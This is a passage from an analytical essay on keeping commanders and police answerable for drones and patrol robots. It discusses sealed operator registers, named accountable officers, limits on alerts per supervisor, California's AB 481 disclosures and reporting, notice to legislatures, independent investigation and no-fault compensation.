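An army could adopt the whole design and still keep every name secret. The public register that Blycha and colleagues propose shows that a machine has a valid registration and an identified legal person behind it, but it contains no names. The registrar reveals that person's identity only as the law allows. For a military drone, the legal person would be the defence department itself, so the officer's name would remain in the military's own records.

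Publishing a digest of the sealed records on the day of a strike would help a little, because a court that obtained the records years later could check that nobody had rewritten them since.

Lost communications cause a different problem, because a commander's cancellation may not reach the machine. In the mountain rescue example, a chip inside the drone applies the rules while it is out of contact, and the drone's authority ends at limits set before launch. If those limits allow six hours and the commander cancels the mission after one, the drone could fly for another five under a cancelled order. The system would record when she cancelled the order and when the drone stopped, so an investigator could see that she had tried to recall it.

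A shorter limit would reduce the delay, but it might make the drone abandon an injured climber. The drone sends its records back when the link returns, so if it crashes before then, they may be lost unless someone recovers the chip. An investigator would still have the signed plan, which shows what the officer allowed the drone to do but not what it did.

### Danger to named operators

Publishing the names of people who control armed robots could expose them to revenge attacks, so a signature can point to a number instead of a name, much like the warrant number that the European Court of Human Rights accepted for helmeted officers. An independent registrar can keep the list that matches numbers to names, and legislators should decide which outsiders may use it.

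An operator's location may be more dangerous to reveal than her name. A police pilot who launches a drone from her car near an armed suspect broadcasts the position of her controls, which the suspect may be able to read on his phone. A session ID would hide the drone's serial number from him but not her location.

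## Offices, public reports and liability rules that keep commanders answerable

A register matching operators' numbers to their names is useful only if someone outside the force is allowed to consult it and can act on what it contains. Several kinds of institution could provide that person, and they differ in whom they would identify and to whom.

| Remedy | Whom it makes visible | To whom |
|---|---|---|
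| A named accountable officer | The officer who answers for a machine | Superiors and investigators; the public only if the force publishes the name |
| A limit on machines per supervisor | Whoever sets the staffing or permits an exception | Inspectors |
| Public approval and reporting | The politicians who approve a machine, and the force that uses it | Residents |
| Notice to a legislature | The unit and commander behind a deployment | A few legislators with access to secrets |
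| Independent investigation | Anyone whose conduct mattered | Investigators, and readers of their report |
| Liability without proof of fault | The organisation that pays | The victim |

Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies properly on patrol robots, so most of the evidence comes from other police equipment or other professions.

### One officer or the whole unit

The simplest remedy is to name, before each machine goes out, an officer who answers for it. British regulators did something similar with banks. Few senior bankers faced penalties after the 2008 financial crisis, so from 2016 regulators made banks assign each main responsibility to a named senior manager. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. A regulator later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620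 because he had not done enough to make sure the sister company was ready.

An officer in charge of a police force's plate readers could have a similar duty. She would have to show that she had found out how often the vendor's threshold produced false alerts, though she would not have to guarantee that every alert was right. The driver's lawyer in the number-plate case could then have questioned a senior officer about a setting that a systems administrator had accepted on his own.

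In a 2020 review by the Bank of England, nearly all the firms surveyed said the banking rules had improved how individuals behaved. This is weak evidence, because firms have a reason to tell a regulator this, and regulators have rarely penalised individuals under the rules.

The main objection to naming a responsible officer is that a force could choose a junior one and let her take the blame for her superiors. To prevent this, the named officer needs the authority to change the machine's settings and to take it off the street. Penalising the organisation as well as the officer also helps. Regulators fined TSB itself £48.65 million, so the bank could hardly present the failure as one man's mistake.

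In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would rest accountability on the military unit instead. They object to meaningful human control, the requirement that people understand and control a weapon well enough to be answerable for its effects. They think it demands direct oversight and a constant ability to intervene. An enemy can jam the radio link this requires, and a machine that waits for a person loses the advantage of speed.

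Under *meaningful human command*, a commander states the purpose of a mission, its limits and the risks she accepts, and the machine works out how to carry it out. Many Western armies already give junior officers this freedom, an approach they call mission command. Accountability then depends on the unit's training, testing, doctrine and shared norms rather than on one person's power to press a stop button.

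Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented battle. A commander sends an unconscious soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle, chooses one of three routes, and tells the vehicle to consult him if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only practical way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not reach him, so it takes the detour without his approval. The commander approves the detour once it is under way, and the soldier reaches the surgeons alive.

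Suppose the soldier had died on the detour. The commander had asked for a say in any delay of that length but did not get one. An inquiry would most need to question whoever programmed or certified the vehicle to relax its limits when it lost contact, and that person might never have met the commander. Hepworth and colleagues insist that human beings remain accountable throughout. But if accountability belongs to the unit as a whole, an inquiry can criticise the unit's training and doctrine without identifying anyone. The proposal would need to name the people responsible for each control, including those who tested the vehicle.

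A rule that demanded constant control would have helped no more, since the commander had no working link. In the story, the commander also sets limits in words that a court could read afterwards. But the story is fiction, and Hepworth and colleagues do not test whether real units would be easier to hold to account. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined, let alone measured, what it means for a machine to understand a commander's intent.

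The researcher Kate Devitt used the same phrase in 2023 for a somewhat different idea. She suggested that commanders write "advance control directives" that set out what a weapon may do in a range of situations. She modelled these on the instructions patients leave about their future medical care. This version would be more useful to an outsider because it produces a document written by a commander.

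### Limits on machines per supervisor

A named supervisor can answer for an alert only if she had time to look at it. If each patrol robot raised 30 alerts an hour, a supervisor of four robots would receive 120 alerts an hour and have 30 seconds for each. The hourly rate is invented, because police forces do not appear to publish real figures.

She would often have less time, because alerts do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes 20 seconds to check, the chance that another comes in before she finishes is 1 − e^(−120 × 20 / 3600), or about 49 per cent. With two robots, the chance falls to 28 per cent.

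Thirty robots that each raised four alerts an hour would give a supervisor the same workload as four robots that each raised thirty, so limiting the alerts per hour for each supervisor makes more sense than limiting the number of machines. A force could meet such a limit by hiring more supervisors, or by raising the match threshold so that the robots report less. Raising the threshold would miss some stolen cars, so someone should have to sign for that decision.

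Limiting how many robots each supervisor watches would raise staffing costs. A fleet of 40 robots working around the clock in three shifts needs 30 supervisors if each watches four robots, and 60 if each watches two. A limit could also slow the response to an emergency, because alerts would wait in a queue when every supervisor was busy. The rules could let a senior officer exceed the limit for an hour if the log recorded her name and reason. If a supervisor then missed an error, an inspector could use the log to identify the officer who had overloaded him.

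There seems to be no study of such limits for patrol robots, and the nearest evidence comes from hospitals. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland limited the number of patients per nurse in 27 public hospitals. Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared them with 28 other hospitals and found that deaths fell at the hospitals with limits relative to the rest. The savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions exceeded the cost of the extra nurses. But while a nurse with fewer patients can do more for each of them, a supervisor with fewer alerts may stop looking, especially if the machine is nearly always right.

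Isaacs and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for decisions about force. If a city allows armed robots at all, software should lock the weapon until a supervisor has approved its use and certified that the use complies with the guidelines. This would add a second identifiable person to the chain of command when the danger is greatest, but it would also cause some delay.

### Public approval in California

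Officers and supervisors mostly answer to people inside their own organisation. California's Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), which took effect in 2022, also makes police forces answer to elected politicians and the public. According to the California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024), the law counts remotely piloted drones and ground vehicles as military equipment, whatever their source. A police force must get approval from its governing body, normally a city council or county board, before it buys, borrows or accepts one as a gift. A California force could not have avoided a vote by using seized money, as New York's police did, or accepted a donated patrol vehicle without approval, as Miami-Dade's sheriff did.

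The force must publish a proposed policy at least 30 days before any public hearing. The policy must explain what the machine is for, what it costs, who independently oversees its use, and how residents can complain. The council may approve the policy only if it finds, among other things, that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe. The police must seek approval again before using the machine for a new purpose. Each year they must report how and why they used the equipment and summarise complaints and any breaches of policy. They must also hold a public meeting within 30 days of the report.

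The law makes the decision to acquire a robot very visible, but not the orders that follow, because the annual report does not have to identify who chose a route or set an alert threshold. A lawyer could also argue that a car that drives itself is not "remotely piloted" and so falls outside the law's definition. A council can settle the question by adding such cars to the list, as the law allows.

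This law led to San Francisco's dispute over armed robots. It prompted the city's supervisors to vote on the issue, according to Har and Lauer (2022) in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, and on 29 November 2022 they voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots carrying explosives in extreme situations where lives were at stake and no alternative was available. The police chief, William Scott, called such use "a last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022).

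City laws in San Francisco need a second vote, which Mission Local describes as usually a technicality. After a week of protest, eight of the eleven supervisors sent the section on robots back for reconsideration. ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* reports that five supervisors switched sides that day and the board banned lethal robots by 8 votes to 3, while Fortune (2022) reports a unanimous vote to ban them "for now", with the issue returning to a committee. The two reports may refer to different votes on the same policy.

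The episode is good evidence that compulsory disclosure can change a decision. Residents could see what the police wanted and which politicians had agreed to it. But a proposal to use robots that kill people is unusually dramatic. A plan to lower the match threshold on a plate reader would probably not bring protesters to City Hall, although it could lead to police holding more people at gunpoint.

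### Reports that few people read

To check whether police obey AB 481, the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, looked at the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments (Lindsay-Poland and Tu, 2026, *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481*). Only seven sheriffs and 16 police departments, 21 per cent of the total, had posted both a policy and every annual report since 2022. At least a dozen agencies had posted no annual report. The law requires the California Highway Patrol to post a policy but not reports. Its page on the subject was in a section about Covid-19 and did not include the policy.

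The survey covers only what was online in February and March 2026, so it may miss reports that councils received on paper. It also overstates how much departments disclose, because a complete set of documents can still leave out important facts. Lindsay-Poland and Tu list Los Angeles among the police departments with complete sets, but the Los Angeles City Controller's *LAPD's Compliance with Military Equipment State Law AB 481* found that the city's police had failed to detail when, why and how they used their equipment. Controller Kenneth Mejia said the next report also fell short and urged the council to reject the department's policy, according to the Davis Vanguard.

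Santa Ana is on the same list. LAist's *Santa Ana police have been violating state military equipment law* reports that a police commander there admitted his department had been out of compliance for two years. "We messed up," he told a community meeting of about ten people. The small audience supports the common complaint that nobody reads these reports. The American Friends Service Committee (2025) found that some governing bodies took their reviews seriously, while others "rubber stamped" policies and reports without comment.

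A professional auditor can make up for some of this. In Sacramento, police leaders asked the city auditor to examine their records after they had to correct earlier counts of their own equipment. The Sacramento Office of the City Auditor's *Audit of Sacramento Police Department’s Military Equipment Use Policy and Inventory Practices* (2025) concluded that the department complied with the law but that the timetable left residents and the council too little time to discuss its reports. The auditors also wanted the council to specify what data the police should collect on equipment use. When they searched for invoices for 46 selected types of equipment, they found that scattered records made it difficult to establish a total for the whole department.

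The Sacramento audit is more informative than the website survey because the auditors interviewed staff, walked through the storerooms and watched a count in progress. A similar audit of patrol robots could compare the robots' settings with the policy the council approved. That would reveal the systems administrator's threshold without relying on ten residents at a meeting to ask about it.

### Model rules and drone flight logs

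The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has drafted rules that deal more directly with standing orders. Barry Friedman, one of Isaacs's co-authors, founded the centre. Under its *Accountability*, human operators would decide where a robot patrols, and logs would automatically record their commands. The police would have to announce in advance where they planned to send a patrol robot and why they chose that place. Anyone holding a conversation through a robot would first have to identify themselves and their agency, which the voice from the robot dog in Atlanta did not do in the footage.

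Outside officials, such as a state attorney general, would audit the police routinely. A person harmed by a breach could sue, or an independent body could provide redress. Without these powers, the rules would only create another set of documents that a force could neglect to post. The rules do not mention alert thresholds, but a legislature could easily add them to the commands that the log must record.

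Police could object that announcing a patrol tells thieves which streets to avoid. The Policing Project would allow exceptions if a force documents significant reasons for secrecy. An exception makes sense for a stake-out, but a force could come to treat every patrol as one unless someone counts the exceptions. No city appears to have adopted the full set of rules, so there are no results to judge them by.

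The Policing Project's *Force* proposes a moratorium on armed robots, including those with less-lethal weapons such as pepper spray. Supporters of arming robots argue that an officer operating one from a safe distance could use a less-lethal weapon where he would otherwise have fired a gun. The Policing Project accepts that this might save lives, but it thinks the risk is too high while police have so little effective oversight and so much protection from liability. A task force could study the question and propose safeguards, including an end to immunity when reckless or negligent use of an armed robot injures someone.

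EFF reports that many cities already run online portals that show the path of each police drone flight and the reason for it, often in real time. A resident who learns a week late that a drone hovered over her garden may be able to look up the flight, which the drone's radio broadcast would not let her do. But the only reason she will see is the one the police recorded. If they wrote "suspicious person", she needs the video to judge whether the drone was filming a burglar or her children.

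Chula Vista's police publish maps of their drone flights but refused to release the video. Arturo Castañares, a newspaper publisher, asked for a month of footage from 2021. The city argued that all of it was exempt as records of police investigations, and a trial judge agreed. In December 2023 a California appeals court held that the exemption did not automatically cover all the footage. The exemption protects footage in an investigation file and footage of a possible crime, but not necessarily footage from a flight to look for a stranded motorist or a roaming mountain lion. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to sort the footage and consider how much work releasing it would take. Later rulings may have changed how much the public can see.

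The city is reasonably concerned about privacy as well as cost. EFF describes leaked drone footage from San Francisco that shows how police can watch innocent people for minutes without their knowledge. Publishing every such video would invade their privacy further. An independent auditor could instead watch a random sample of flights and compare what the camera filmed with the reason logged for each flight.

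### Notice to a legislature

Military operations are usually too secret for public maps and open meetings. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose that the government notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for an attack that could affect civilian infrastructure. Although they write about cyber weapons, their way of dividing up the evidence works equally well for armed robots.

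People often treat three separate findings as one. *Technical attribution* establishes which state's system acted. *Operational attribution* identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated it. *Command attribution* establishes that the commander who authorised the system knew, or should have known, what kind of acts it would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones. In the case of the two farmers shot by a border robot, the bullets might show which army owned the robot. Investigators would need the deployment record to identify the captain and his target rule, and the test reports and messages to find out what the colonel knew.

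An investigation can identify the country behind an attack without finding out who ordered it. Malik and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. The technical evidence points strongly to the United States and Israel, but no public record identifies the unit or commander who authorised the attack. Missile fragments at the school in Minab likewise pointed outside investigators to a country, but not to a unit or commander.

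The 72-hour notice would confirm that officials had identified internally who deployed the system and who commanded it. It would also describe the targets and the foreseeable harm to others. The committee could then question the operation's reviewers in a closed session. Malik and colleagues expect this to discourage empty paperwork, because a misleading summary is easy to write but hard to defend consistently under questioning. They say they know of no direct test of this idea.

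They found that secrecy laws are a bigger obstacle than they had expected. They examined oversight bodies in the United States, Britain, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude particular operations. Britain's committee can examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over, so the prime minister can veto scrutiny of their own government. Australia's committee cannot review particular operations. The American intelligence committees may be the exception, but only for covert action, not for ordinary military operations.

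Malik and colleagues scored the six bodies themselves. They checked their work with three copies of an AI model, which agreed that only one body qualified, but no independent human expert reviewed the scores. An error about one country would hardly change the general pattern, which rests on the wording of the statutes.

Malik and colleagues suggest a compromise based on Canadian law. A Canadian minister can block the review of an ongoing operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. They would add a duty to hand over the authorisation record at the start, so that somebody outside the government holds it from then on. American law already sets a 48-hour deadline for telling Congress about some sensitive operations, including raids to kill or capture a particular person and certain military cyber operations.

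If the duty applied only after officials had made a formal finding about who was in command, a government could evade it by not making one. Malik and colleagues therefore want the duty to begin with the authorisation itself. But an army might authorise a robotic border patrol once and run it for five years, changing the target rule many times. The committee would learn about the fifty-metre rule only if each important change required a new notice.

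The farmers' families would learn nothing directly and would depend on a few legislators, who may be unable to repeat what they have heard and may belong to the party that sent the robots. Notifying the legislators is still better than nothing, because it creates a dated record that the army cannot later deny having made.

### Independent investigators

A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows some of what an outside investigator can find. On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Police found that the safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, looked beyond the driver and found that Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing, had cut the staff in each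 car from two to one, and had done too little to check whether the remaining person was watching the road. The board also criticised Arizona's oversight of such tests.

The NTSB's investigation made those earlier decisions public, and a full account of the wrongly flagged number plate would have to do the same. But an investigation can expose a moral crumple zone without changing who takes the legal blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

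The inquiry took about 20 months, and no country could afford one for every false alert. Isaacs and colleagues would require an independent, public review each time a police robot used force. For lesser harms, an inspector could examine a random sample of cases, which would cost much less and prevent a force from choosing which of its mistakes the inspector saw.

Investigators also need powers that armies seldom grant to outsiders. MSF never got the international inquiry it wanted into Kunduz, and the US government did not answer the UN mission on Minab. The NTSB could demand Uber's records because American law gave it that authority. A similar body for military robots would need legal authority to read classified files and to publish its findings without the approval of the command it had investigated.

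### Paying without proof of fault

Someone harmed by a robot may need money long before anyone has traced the chain of command. Existing law usually requires victims to prove that a particular person or policy was at fault, and liability without proof of fault would remove that burden. In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed such an approach for war, which she called "war torts". A state would be liable for serious violations of the laws of war by its autonomous weapons, even if no individual had acted intentionally or recklessly. The farmers' families would not have to prove what the captain knew when he wrote his rule. They would still need a court or commission willing to hear their claims, and no state appears to have set one up for this purpose.

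Isaacs and colleagues propose compensating victims of police robots outside the courts, because some harm will occur even under strong safeguards and qualified immunity is likely to defeat many lawsuits.

The chief objection to a compensation scheme for robots is that payment would replace blame. A city might come to treat wrongful stops as a running cost. Something like this already happens with human officers. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, studied civil rights cases against police in dozens of American jurisdictions from 2006 to 2011 and found that governments paid about 99.98 per cent of the money that claimants received. The scheme would therefore remove less personal liability than it might seem to, but it could also remove lawsuits, which let lawyers question people and read their emails.

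New Zealand separates compensating injured people from investigating what went wrong. Since 1974 a public scheme has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return they generally cannot sue for compensation. A patient who wants to know what a doctor did wrong can complain to a separate commissioner, who can investigate and publish findings. A city could likewise pay a wrongly stopped driver within weeks and still refer the stop to an inspector.

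Courts could also shift the burden of proof. Isaacs and colleagues discuss a suggestion from the debate over self-driving cars that a judge could infer from the accident itself that the robot's software was faulty, and the manufacturer would then have to produce evidence to the contrary. They caution that cars are an imperfect model, since police often intend the harm that a robot does. The rule would suit the number-plate case better than most because the vendor, to avoid paying, would have a strong reason to show that its software could have used a higher threshold and that someone in the police force had accepted the lower one.
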